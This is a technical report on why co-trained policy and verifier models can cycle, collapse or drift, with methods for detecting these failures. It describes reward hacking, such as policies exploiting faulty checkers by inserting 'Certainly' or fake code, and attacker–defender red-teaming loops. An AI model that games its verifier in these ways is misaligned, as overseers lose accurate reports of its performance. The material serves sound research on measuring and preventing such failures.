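# Signs of instability when language models and their verifiers are trained in a loop

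## What these training loops are and how they could fail to settle

A language model writes by choosing one fragment of text after another according to learned probabilities. After the model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from an answer key for a sum, or from a test for a computer program. Most requests can't be checked this way, so developers train a second model to score the answers. The model that writes the answers is called the policy, and the one that scores them is called the verifier. In this report, "verifier" covers several designs: a reward model gives each answer a number, a judge reads the answer and gives a verdict, and a discriminator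 tries to tell the policy's answers from those of people or experts.

A verifier is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those, and it starts to earn reward from the verifier's mistakes on unfamiliar text. Developers therefore often retrain the verifier on the policy's newer answers, which creates a loop in which each model's training target shifts as the other model changes. The two models are not guaranteed to settle. The best-studied precedent is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 design in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. GANs are notorious for cycling and collapsing during training.

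### One round of the loop

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the training loop for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences supply the labels. Most other loops are variations on it. One round works as follows.

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt in a set.
2. A labeller marks the better answer of each pair. In practice this is a person; in controlled experiments a much larger reward model often stands in.
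3. The verifier trains on the marked pairs. If it gives the answers scores $R_0$ and $R_1$, the formula $1/(1+e^{R_1-R_0})$ turns them into a probability that the first answer is better, and training raises the probability of the choices the labeller made.
4. The policy trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the new verifier.
5. The resulting policy writes the answers for the next round.

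In step 4 the policy does not maximise the bare score. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ it maximises

$$R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this training, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the policy from the reference. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers to which the reference gives little. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy gives one of them 90 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37.

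### Three choices that separate the loops

Training loops differ in how often they update the verifier. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) trains a policy, called the prover, to write solutions that a smaller verifier can check. It trains the verifier to completion, then freezes it while the prover trains. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) updates both models in every training step. The update schedule determines how long one model can exploit the other's weaknesses before the other is updated.

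The loops also differ in what anchors the verifier, meaning a source of truth that neither model can change. Kirchner's group and Hong's both use answer keys to math problems. RLHF relies on preference labels. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) has only expert answers, which its discriminator must distinguish from the policy's. Some loops have no anchor, because the model being trained also gives the verdicts.

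Finally, weights may carry over from one round to the next or start afresh. Kirchner and colleagues restart both models every round, so only the verifier's mixture of training data carries information from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues restart the reward model each round but compare policies that restart with policies that continue. Continuing saves work, but a bad behavior learned in an early round may never go away.

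| Kind of loop | When the verifier changes | Outside anchor | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted reward model (RLHF) | Between rounds | Preference labels | Reward model usually restarts; policy does either |
| Prover–verifier game | Between rounds | Answer keys | Both restart |
| Reward model updated during the run | Every step | Answer keys | Both carry over |
| Discriminator against policy | Every step | Expert answers | Carry over, in one shared model |
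| Policy as its own judge | When the judging model takes on new weights | Sometimes none | One model in both roles |
| Attacker and defender | Every iteration | Automatic checks and rubrics | Both carry over |

The last row fits the scheme loosely. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) ran self-play training at OpenAI in which an attacker model tries to make defender models misbehave. The second model is an opponent rather than a verifier, and programs and written rubrics provide the scores. The row belongs in the table because each side still adapts to the other.

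### What can go wrong

Overoptimisation, where the verifier's score keeps rising while true quality falls, can happen even when the model and verifier aren't trained in a loop. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy trained for 150 steps against a deliberately flawed verifier ended with a score of 0.940 from that verifier, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The same starting policy, trained on the exact reward, reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, so the task was learnable.

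A rising reward curve can also reflect both real learning and exploitation of the verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak verifier, which agreed with a panel of reference models on 76 to 82 per cent of verdicts, with a strong one, which agreed on 92 per cent. The policy trained against the weak verifier peaked at step 200, while the one trained against the strong verifier was still improving at the final checkpoint. Even so, the panel rejected some of the work that the strong verifier newly credited. A better verifier reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, which is much of the case for refitting the verifier.

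The remaining failures arise from the loop itself, and the examples given here are invented. Oscillation, or cycling, is a return to earlier behaviour or weaknesses without lasting gain. For example, the policy pads its answers until the verifier penalises length, then answers too briefly until the verifier penalises brevity, and then pads again. Collapse is a fall in quality or diversity, as measured from outside the loop, from which the run does not recover. Every request for a poem might come to produce nearly the same poem, whatever later verifiers reward. In arms-race drift, the policy and verifier keep changing in response to each other while outside measures stay flat or worsen. Each round might bring a new flattering phrase and a new penalty for it, while accuracy on a fixed answer key stays the same.

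Change on both sides is therefore not a problem in itself. Wallace and colleagues saw attackers find a strategy, then switch to another as the defenders learned to resist it. The defenders' robustness on separate tests rose almost throughout, so this race was not drift in the sense used here.

### The record of generative adversarial networks

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) showed clear early examples of cycling in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained a small GAN on points drawn from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator should have learned to produce points in all eight, but it put nearly all its output into one cluster. When the discriminator learned to reject that cluster, the generator moved to another, and this repeated without settling. A larger GAN trained on handwritten digits similarly rotated through a series of digit-like blobs.

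Metz and colleagues explain that, against any fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the sample that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Each generator step therefore partly collapses the output towards one point, and each discriminator step then makes the discriminator less likely to rate that point as real. They compare the pattern to rock-paper-scissors. Their remedy was to make the generator's update account for the discriminator's next few steps. The eight-cluster GAN converged when the update accounted for ten steps. On a harder dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, and with a small discriminator, the number of kinds the generator produced rose from about 31 to about 327, which still left two thirds missing.

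Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, called non-convergence the largest problem facing GANs and wrote that in practice they "often seem to oscillate". He added that there was no theoretical argument at the time, either way, about whether GANs built from deep networks should converge.

### A game with two numbers

A much smaller game shows how circling can arise when both players do exactly what they should. One player controls a number $x$ and wants the product $xy$ to be small. The other controls $y$ and wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where neither can gain by moving alone. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, used this game to explain why training by gradient steps (small moves in whatever direction helps most at the moment) might fail. If both players step at once, with step size $\eta$, the updates are

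$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding the two equations gives the exact rule that Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

The pair spirals away from the equilibrium. With $\eta=0.1$, its distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, or about 1.64 over 100 steps, and it completes one turn about every 63 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the path is a circle. This result is older than GANs. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) credits it to Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983.

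Most language model loops take turns, so the alternating version of the game, in which $y$ moves after seeing the new $x$, matters more. Gidel and colleagues show that the distance then stays within fixed bounds but does not shrink to zero, so the players keep circling instead of spiraling outward.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) connects the game to actual GANs with a slightly larger example. The generator produces a single number, the real data consist only of the number zero, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin. While the generator is away from zero, the discriminator's slope steepens and pushes it back. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches zero, so the generator overshoots and the process repeats from the other side.

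What stops the circling is a force towards the centre. Add a pull of strength $\gamma$ towards zero on both players:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta(y_t+\gamma x_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta(x_t-\gamma y_t).$$

The squared distance now changes by a factor of $(1-\eta\gamma)^2+\eta^2$ per step. With the step size $\eta$ and the strength of the pull $\gamma$ both at 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is about 0.61 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times without the pull. Doubling the step size to 0.2 with the same pull is enough to make the distance grow again, though slowly.

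A pull on one player alone can be enough. Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalising only the discriminator makes their example converge for small enough steps. In the $xy$ game with simultaneous steps, the step size $\eta$ must be smaller than the strength of the pull $\gamma$, so setting both to 0.1, which worked for a two-sided pull, only keeps the orbit at a constant size. They also tried a penalty of this kind on full-size image GANs. It kept training stable, even on a collection with 1,000 classes, whereas training without it quickly collapsed to a few kinds of picture.

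### How much of this carries over

Rotation in a toy game does not prove that a large network will fail to settle. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) measured the direction of both players' updates near the end of GAN training on handwritten digits and small photographs. They found marked rotation in every case. Most runs still reached a point that attracted the pair from all nearby positions, and the images were good. The players can therefore circle a resting point and still reach it, provided the inward pull is strong enough.

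At the points where these GANs settled, the generator could still have lowered its loss if the discriminator had been frozen. It stayed there only because the discriminator kept responding to its changes. If language model loops behave likewise, a verifier frozen at the end of a healthy run may still be exploitable, so finding an exploit in it would not by itself show that the loop had been unstable.

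The KL penalty is only analogous to the pull in the equations. The pull in the game moves the players' numbers towards the equilibrium, whereas the KL penalty draws the policy's probabilities towards those of a reference model, usually the model that training started from, and does not act on the verifier. The reference model may also change during training. Hong and colleagues reset it to the current policy at every iteration, which limits how far the policy moves each time but does not pull it back towards the start. The usual KL coefficients, such as 0.0001 in Wolf's experiments, cannot be read as values of $\gamma$.

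The discriminator gives an image generator the exact direction in which to change each pixel, but words are discrete, so no such direction exists for text. Goodfellow listed reinforcement learning as one of the ways around this. The policy then has to learn from scores on the answers it samples, which makes the signal noisier and hides any verifier weakness that its samples never expose. In addition, Mescheder's convergence proof for general GANs holds only close to an equilibrium, and nobody knows how close a language model with billions of weights starts.

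The largest difference is probably whether the verifier's training target is fixed. In the $xy$ game, the best $y$ flips from one extreme to the other whenever $x$ changes sign. A verifier trained on answer keys has a fixed target, because changes in the policy affect which mistakes the verifier is shown but not which solutions are correct. A discriminator is trained to distinguish the policy's current answers from expert ones, so its target shifts with every policy update. This suggests that the worry inherited from GANs applies most directly to discriminator loops and less to loops with answer keys. Even with answer keys, a verifier refitted only on the latest answers can lose the ability to detect an old mistake, and the policy can then start making it again.

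## How to tell oscillation, collapse and drift from ordinary learning

The policy's score from the current verifier is the easiest number to plot during a run, but it is a poor guide to stability because both models change between points on the curve. A flat line could mean that both are steadily improving, that they are cycling endlessly, or that neither is changing. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found the same problem in simulations of two populations evolving in response to each other, and called such plots "effectively meaningless". Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, found the loss curves of GANs similarly uninformative, because the generator and discriminator can each undo the other's progress.

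Telling these cases apart takes seven steps, listed here in working order.

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Save both models regularly | Nothing alone, but steps 3 and 4 need the saved versions | Anything that comes and goes between saves | Disk space |
| 2. Score the policy with an outside grader | Overoptimisation, collapse, drift | Faults that the test questions don't touch | Low with answer keys, high with people |
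| 3. Fill in a cross-play grid | Old weaknesses that return | Exploits that neither side found; loss of variety | One test per pair of versions, no training |
| 4. Train a fresh adversary against each saved verifier | Weaknesses that the run never exposed | Exploits beyond the adversary's training budget | One training run per verifier |
| 5. Log reward variance, entropy, length and refusals | Early signs of trouble | The cause | Almost none |
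| 6. Repeat over seeds, and run for longer | Late and occasional failures | Failures too rare for the number of seeds | Multiplies the whole bill |
| 7. Repeat with the verifier frozen | Whether the failure needed an updated verifier | Why the frozen run fails, if it does | One more run per seed |

### Saved versions and an outside grader

Testing every saved version on the same prompts with the same random seeds ensures that any difference comes from the models. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) does this. At each checkpoint, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of the same 26 harmful requests, and none of these attacks is used for training.

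How often to save checkpoints depends on how fast training might cycle. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved rock-paper-scissors players that completed a cycle in about 40 generations. Saving the players every 40 generations would have recorded them at the same point in the cycle each time, and they would have appeared not to change. Nobody knows a cycle's length in advance, so it is safer to save often and delete the extra checkpoints later.

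An outside grader is any measure that the loop never trains on, such as an answer key, human judges or a much larger reward model. Its score belongs on the same plot as the verifier's. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call these curves oracle reward and verifier reward. The curves diverge under overoptimisation, and a collapse is visible in the oracle reward regardless of how the verifier reward changes.

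Small tests make this comparison unreliable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that detecting a difference of one or two percentage points takes about 2,000 questions. AIME 2025, a mathematics contest many papers use as a test, has 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

Accuracy on one answer per question also doesn't show a loss of variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction* therefore compares the spread of the attacker's outputs with that of the untrained attacker's outputs. It repeats the comparison among attacks of similar length, so that a change in length isn't mistaken for a change in variety.

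### The cross-play grid

In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from every earlier generation. The equivalent for an attack loop is to test every saved attacker against every saved defender and record the results in a grid. Each cell holds the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker makes the defender fail. For a policy and a verifier, a cell can hold the share of the policy's wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The cell should also hold the share of right answers the verifier accepts, because a verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the first measure.

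In this invented example, two loops have each saved three attackers (A1 to A3) and three defenders (D1 to D3). Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| | Progress: D1 | D2 | D3 | Cycling: D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 40 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| **A2** | 70 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| **A3** | 85 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 40 |

The usual training curve plots only the current attacker against the current defender (A1 against D1, A2 against D2, A3 against D3). Its values are 40, 40, 40 in both loops.

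The loops differ away from that diagonal. In the progress loop, A1's success rate falls from 40 to 10 to 5 per cent as the defenders improve, while the success rate against D1 rises from 40 to 70 to 85 per cent as the attackers improve. In the cycling loop, A2 beats D3 only 10 per cent of the time, but A1 beats D3 60 per cent of the time, so the newest defender resists the oldest attacker less well than D1 did. The newest attacker is also worse against D1, beating it only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for A1.

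Comparing each version only with the previous round would not have shown the cycle. In both loops each defender holds the previous attacker to 10 per cent, and each new attacker does well against the previous defender. The results reverse only between versions two rounds apart, in the corners of the grid.

This limits which pairings a team can skip to save money. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) tested 20 saved generators against 20 saved discriminators from one GAN run, 400 pairings in all. They then left out the pairings between distant versions and summarised the rest with a rating system like the one for chess players. The ratings still tracked the model's improvement, but detecting cycling requires the distant pairings. A rating also places every player on a single scale, which would hide the cycling in the invented loop, where every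 row and column averages 36.7 per cent. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains simulated badminton players against each other, treats the full matrix as more informative than an average because a player can beat recent opponents and still lose to an older style.

A policy–verifier grid saves more compute. The policy's answers don't depend on which verifier scores them, so each saved policy needs to generate its answers only once, and every saved verifier can score the same set. An attack grid takes more compute because each defender must generate new responses. With 100 attempts per cell and a true rate of 40 per cent, the standard error is about 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish a rate of 5 per cent from 60 per cent, but not 35 per cent from 40 per cent.

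In an ideal grid, progress appears as gradual shading and cycling as diagonal bands, but real grids are seldom this tidy. Of the 22 published grids that Cartlidge and Bullock found, 8 showed smooth progress, 4 were nearly uniform, 10 were an irregular patchwork, and none showed regular bands. Their own simulations produced the patchwork both from irregular cycling and from random change, so the pattern alone is not enough to tell which occurred.

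One recommendation is to add evidence specific to the problem, such as a timeline of when each player favoured each move. For language models, labelling the policy's or attacker's strategies can serve the same purpose. *Attacker Diversity Reduction* sorts successful attacks into seven families plus "other" and reports each family's share. A family that disappears and later returns at its old success rate is evidence of cycling.

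Arms-race drift can produce a perfect progress grid, since each side can get steadily better at beating the other's past versions while accuracy on an answer key stays flat. In that case, only the outside grader will show the drift.

Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) published a real grid of results for language models in *FORK*. They let an attacker and a guardrail, a model that approves or blocks another model's actions, improve in turn. Both sides revised written instructions rather than weights, so the system only resembles the loops considered here. Averaged over all attackers, the success rate fell from 51.0 per cent against the initial guardrail to 32.7 per cent against its second revision. Two further revisions brought no improvement, and Man and colleagues deployed the second.

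Their second attacker did better against the third revision than either later attacker, a possible sign of a returning weakness. The evidence is weak because the grid comes from a single run on 65 training scenarios, where each scenario is worth about 1.5 points. When a new attacker improved on its predecessor against the current guardrail, the gain was one to three scenarios. Wallace and colleagues also ran a cross-checkpoint test for GPT-Red.

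If a grid shows cycling, the usual remedy is to train against past opponents as well as the latest one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a version that picks opponents evenly from all previous policies. This prevents the cycles, but the learner plays many games against opponents too weak for it to learn anything from.

### A fresh adversary and the steps it needs

A cross-play grid contains only the opponents that the run produced. Training a new adversary against a frozen copy of a saved verifier can show what else could beat it.

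Grnarova and colleagues developed this test for GANs using the duality gap, a quantity from game theory. If one player chooses $u$ to make a payoff $M$ small and the other chooses $v$ to make it large, the gap is

$$\mathrm{DG}(u,v)=\max_{v'}M(u,v')-\min_{u'}M(u',v).$$

The duality gap measures how much the two players could gain in total if each switched to its best reply to the other's current position. It is zero at an equilibrium. In the game with payoff $xy$, where $x$ and $y$ each lie between −1 and 1, the gap is $|x|+|y|$. If the players circle the equilibrium at distance $r$, the gap stays between $r$ and about $1.41r$, which shows that they have not settled. The payoff passes through its equilibrium value of zero four times in every turn, so a single reading of it may not show that the players are still circling.

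In Grnarova's experiments, a GAN that kept jumping between clusters of data had a large gap that fluctuated. Another GAN ended up producing only a single handwritten digit, and its gap was flat but well above zero. Both the level and the trend of the gap therefore matter. Grnarova and colleagues used separate data to train the GAN, train the adversaries and compute the gap, so that an adversary couldn't score well by memorising examples.

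Computing a true best reply is impractical for a language model. Steps to exploit is a workable substitute:

1. Choose a threshold for success, for example that the verifier accepts 80 per cent of the adversary's wrong answers.
2. Start every adversary from the same model, with the same settings and training prompts.
3. Train it against one frozen verifier, and count the steps until it passes the threshold on new prompts.
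4. Repeat for verifiers from later rounds.

If the number of steps the adversary needs to reach the threshold rises over successive rounds, as Kirchner and colleagues found, the verifier is becoming harder to fool. This trend is more informative than whether an exploit exists, because even a healthy loop may leave some exploits. If the adversary doesn't reach the threshold within 1,000 steps, for example, the result is only a lower bound on the number needed and doesn't show that the verifier is secure.

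The adversary's starting weights can also make the duality gap misleading. To save time, Grnarova and colleagues started each adversary from the weights of the player it replaced. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, showed that such an adversary can start where no small change helps, so the measured gap is zero even though the GAN has not reached equilibrium. Adding a little random noise to the starting weights usually let the adversary improve. For language models, it is sensible to start at least one adversary from a different model, because a policy that has lost its variety may never sample the answer that would fool the verifier.

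This test takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues needed about 48 GPU-hours to run 1,200 steps on a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. At that rate, testing ten saved verifiers with one full-length adversary each would take about 480 GPU-hours.

### What to log while the run is going

Reward variance is one of several warning signs that take almost no effort to record. It matters in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every answer earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. Lee and colleagues found that the share of such groups stayed below 0.35 in their stable runs but passed 0.5 in collapsing runs about 200 steps before accuracy fell.

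A lack of reward variance within groups isn't specific to collapse. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the policy learned within about 50 steps to win reward for nearly every answer, right or wrong, and its true performance then stopped improving but did not fall. A policy that has mastered its training questions will also produce groups with no variance.

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next words. A steep fall means the policy is settling into a few phrasings, though some fall is normal as a model learns. Output length helps to spot a verifier that favours long or short answers. A length that swings back and forth over several rounds would be direct evidence of oscillation.

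In attack loops, refusals of harmless requests need to be plotted separately, because a defender that refuses everything blocks every attack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) removes the incentive to refuse everything by mixing harmless prompts into the defender's training and rewarding useful replies. Man and colleagues checked for the same failure in their grid. Across all guardrail versions, the assistant completed between 81.5 and 85.6 per cent of harmless tasks when no attacker was present, so the guardrail had not become robust by blocking ordinary work.

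### More seeds and longer runs

Lee and colleagues trained one configuration twice, changing only the random seed. At step 400, the runs scored 88.6 and 87.8 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. At step 1,200, they scored 84.4 and 59.6 per cent. Reporting either run alone, or stopping both at step 400, would have misled readers. Answer length diverged before accuracy did. At step 400, the run that later failed averaged 2,778 tokens (word fragments) per answer, compared with 4,678 for the other.

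Stopping when the score peaks is reasonable for a team that wants a good model, but it leaves no record of whether the loop stays stable afterward. A run intended to show that a loop settles should continue well past the peak, with the outside grader still scoring the model.

Success on a few seeds is also weak evidence of stability. If one run in five fails, three seeds will all succeed about half the time, and ten will all succeed about one time in nine. Few teams can run ten full loops, so researchers who claim stability from three seeds should state how high a failure rate would still be consistent with their results.

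### The frozen-verifier control

When a loop collapses, the cause may be the verifier's updates or an unrelated failure in the policy's own training. Repeating the run with the same starting weights, prompts, seeds and settings, but with the verifier frozen in its initial state, can help show which. Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with a fixed reward model. Some attack loops already include much of this control. *Learning to Attack and Defend* has a mode that trains only the attacker, against a frozen defender, to prepare the attacker for co-training.

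If the loop collapses across several seeds and the run with a frozen verifier doesn't, the verifier updates are the likely cause. A collapse in both is harder to interpret, because the frozen run may have failed through overoptimisation, which updating the verifier is supposed to prevent, while the loop failed for some other reason. Where an answer key exists, a third run rewarded only for matching the key helps to separate these cases. If that run fails too, neither an exploitable learned verifier nor its updates can be the whole explanation.

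A frozen opponent can also be used only for measurement. *Attacker Diversity Reduction* scores its attackers against a frozen defender, so changes in their success come from their own learning. This takes far less compute than another training run, but it can't show how the attackers would have developed if the defender had been frozen throughout training.

### Collapses with a scoring rule that never changes

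The control is necessary because reinforcement learning can collapse even without a loop. Lee and colleagues trained their model to solve mathematics problems in fewer words. A program checked each final answer, and a fixed formula added a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. They counted a run as collapsed when mean reasoning length fell below a threshold (500 tokens on MATH-500) and accuracy stayed at least 5 per cent below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps.

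Few papers define collapse so explicitly, and the criterion makes runs comparable. But a model that kept writing at length while its accuracy fell would never meet it. Lee and colleagues also tested accuracy only every 200 steps, so two bad results in a row could satisfy the accuracy condition.

All three runs that extended the length term to wrong answers collapsed, even with a weight of 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on correct answers. The paper's explanation depends on shorter wrong answers getting more reward, but the formula printed for these three runs gives longer wrong answers more reward, so the cause of the collapses is less certain than the collapses themselves. A separate run with a plain length penalty on every answer also collapsed.

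Restricting the bonus to correct answers removed the systematic failure, but one of the two seeds still collapsed, even though they had looked alike at step 400. Lee and colleagues suggest that once correct answers become uniformly short, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation, which turns trivial differences in length into large updates.

The seed that didn't collapse also got worse. It finished 4.2 points below its peak on MATH-500, which was too small a drop to count as collapse. But it scored 10.0 per cent on AIME 2025, where the untrained model had scored 30.0, and 33.2 per cent on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, where the untrained model had scored 55.3. The AIME drop is only six questions. The OlympiadBench drop is far too large to be chance, and a team using MATH-500 as its only external benchmark would have missed it.

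Egashira and colleagues studied a different cause, a fixed verifier with consistent mistakes. Their task was long sums with decimals, so they knew every correct answer, and they planted errors in the program that checked them. With an accurate checker, both of their models went from solving about 20 per cent of the problems to about 90. The planted errors had three kinds of effect:

- **Delay.** Random errors, and consistent rejection of some correct answers, slowed learning but left the final level about the same.
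- **Plateau.** When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it. Its reasoning stayed mostly sound, but it stopped improving early.
- **Collapse.** When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the policy learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result. Its true score fell almost to zero.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low led to a plateau. One that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse results, especially in the larger model. For word triggers, the outcome depended more on how often the policy already used the phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases that accompanied poor answers led to collapse.

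Using true rewards from an accurate checker on one step in ten rescued most of the plateauing runs, while the collapsing run needed them on one step in two. In most cases the policy still triggered the faulty checker's mistake but learned to reason correctly as well. A policy can therefore score well on an outside measure while still exploiting its checker, which is one more reason to train fresh adversaries.

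The third cause is a mismatch between two programs. Most teams generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute weight updates with another. Given identical weights, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, traced four failed runs at ByteDance to this mismatch. The runs trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve problems using tools. Each learned steadily for a while, then its gradient norm (the size of the proposed weight update) exploded and the model collapsed. Liu and colleagues have since limited the paper's claims to the runs that support them and corrected some derivations and readings of the graphs.

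*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides a cleaner test by changing only the generating program, so that its probabilities exactly match the training program's. With ordinary software, a 30-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate after step 280, and its score on a separate mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With matching software, the model kept improving and reached 0.534.

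In the same study, a smaller model's training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, fell again after about step 1,610 and was near zero by step 1,665. In a co-trained loop, a reader might well have mistaken that first fall and recovery for oscillation between policy and verifier. The KL divergence between the policy before and after each update would not have helped detect the decline early in this run, because it stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

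Measuring the mismatch only at the start isn't enough. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, found that it grew during training in a 30-billion-parameter model, and that a correction to the training objective slowed its growth and improved accuracy on a validation test. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch depends on where the model's weights have moved, and that smaller updates suppress it. This complicates the frozen-verifier control, because an updated verifier leads the policy to different weights, where the mismatch may be larger. A loop could therefore collapse for numerical reasons while the run with a frozen verifier does not. Logging the mismatch in both runs, or using matching software for both, helps avoid attributing its effects to the verifier's updates.

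## Refitting the reward model between rounds of human-feedback training

Companies that train chat models on human preferences usually refit the reward model as training continues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production training as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes collecting new preferences on the latest version's answers before each new round.

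Training over several rounds forces three choices that a single round does not, and Wolf and colleagues tested the main options for each.

### Data, reward model and starting policy

After several rounds, a developer has several sets of labelled pairs. The reward model can train on the newest set alone, on all of them together, or on equal-sized samples from each that keep the total number of pairs constant. The newest set matches the current policy best but may leave out weaknesses from earlier rounds.

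The policy can then train against the newest reward model or against a combination of all those fitted so far. Wolf and colleagues tried the mean of the models' scores, a single model made by averaging their weights, and the lowest of their scores, known as worst-case optimisation. Under worst-case optimisation, an exploit raises the reward only if it works on every saved reward model, so the older models help protect against weaknesses found in earlier rounds.

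The idea comes from work on single rounds of training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes training five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. When the lowest of the five scores was used as the reward, with a KL coefficient of 0.01, the study saw no overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered final performance.

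The third choice is where the policy starts each round. It can restart from the base policy, meaning the model as it stood after learning from example answers and before any reinforcement learning. It can continue from the previous round's final weights. Or it can start in between, from

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\eta$ sets how much of the last round's movement to keep. Setting $\eta=1$ means continuing, and $\eta=0$ means restarting.

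### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues used small models so that they could do many runs. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. In each round, it labelled one pair of answers for each of 1,000 instructions, the reward model trained on the labels, and the policy trained for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the current reward model and the gold model both scored the policy's answers to 2,000 instructions that had not been used to train the policy or the reward model.

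Each configuration ran for four rounds with eight random seeds. The configuration that used only the newest data, only the newest reward model and a restarted policy had only four seeds because compute was limited. One seed took about 35 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, plus about 18 hours for the gold model to score the results.

In round one, the policy showed the usual overoptimisation, and its gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the base policy exceeded about 200 nats. By round four, policies that had been restarted each round kept positive gold scores at the same distances, whichever data they used. The gap between the gold score and the reward model's score narrowed from round to round. For most methods the gains shrank after about three rounds, and every configuration still showed slight overoptimisation in round four.

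In the restarted runs, every round begins from the same policy weights and lasts the same number of steps, so the first round, which comes before any refitting, serves as a control. Later rounds reach better gold scores, which is good evidence that replacing the reward model helped.

Keeping all the data worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and the advantage was already visible in round two. But by round four that reward model had trained on 4,000 labelled pairs, while the others had trained on 1,000. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier findings that more training data reduces overoptimisation even in a single round. The equal sample held the total constant, so it is the fairer test of whether old data matters because it is old. It only slightly outperformed the newest data alone, so forgotten weaknesses seem to have played a small part in these runs.

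Some of the improvement between rounds also probably came from having more labels. Coste and colleagues normally trained on 46,000 prompts, far more than Wolf's first reward model had. A useful extra run would have collected all 4,000 pairs from the base policy at once and fitted a single reward model to them.

Combining reward models helped less than keeping all the data. With 70 million parameters, the ensembles and the averaged model did about as well as the newest reward model alone. By round four, the mean and worst-case ensembles with 160 million parameters approached the results of keeping all the data. Ensembles could therefore help a team that has kept its old reward models but can't keep its old data, though scoring every answer with several models adds computation to each training step.

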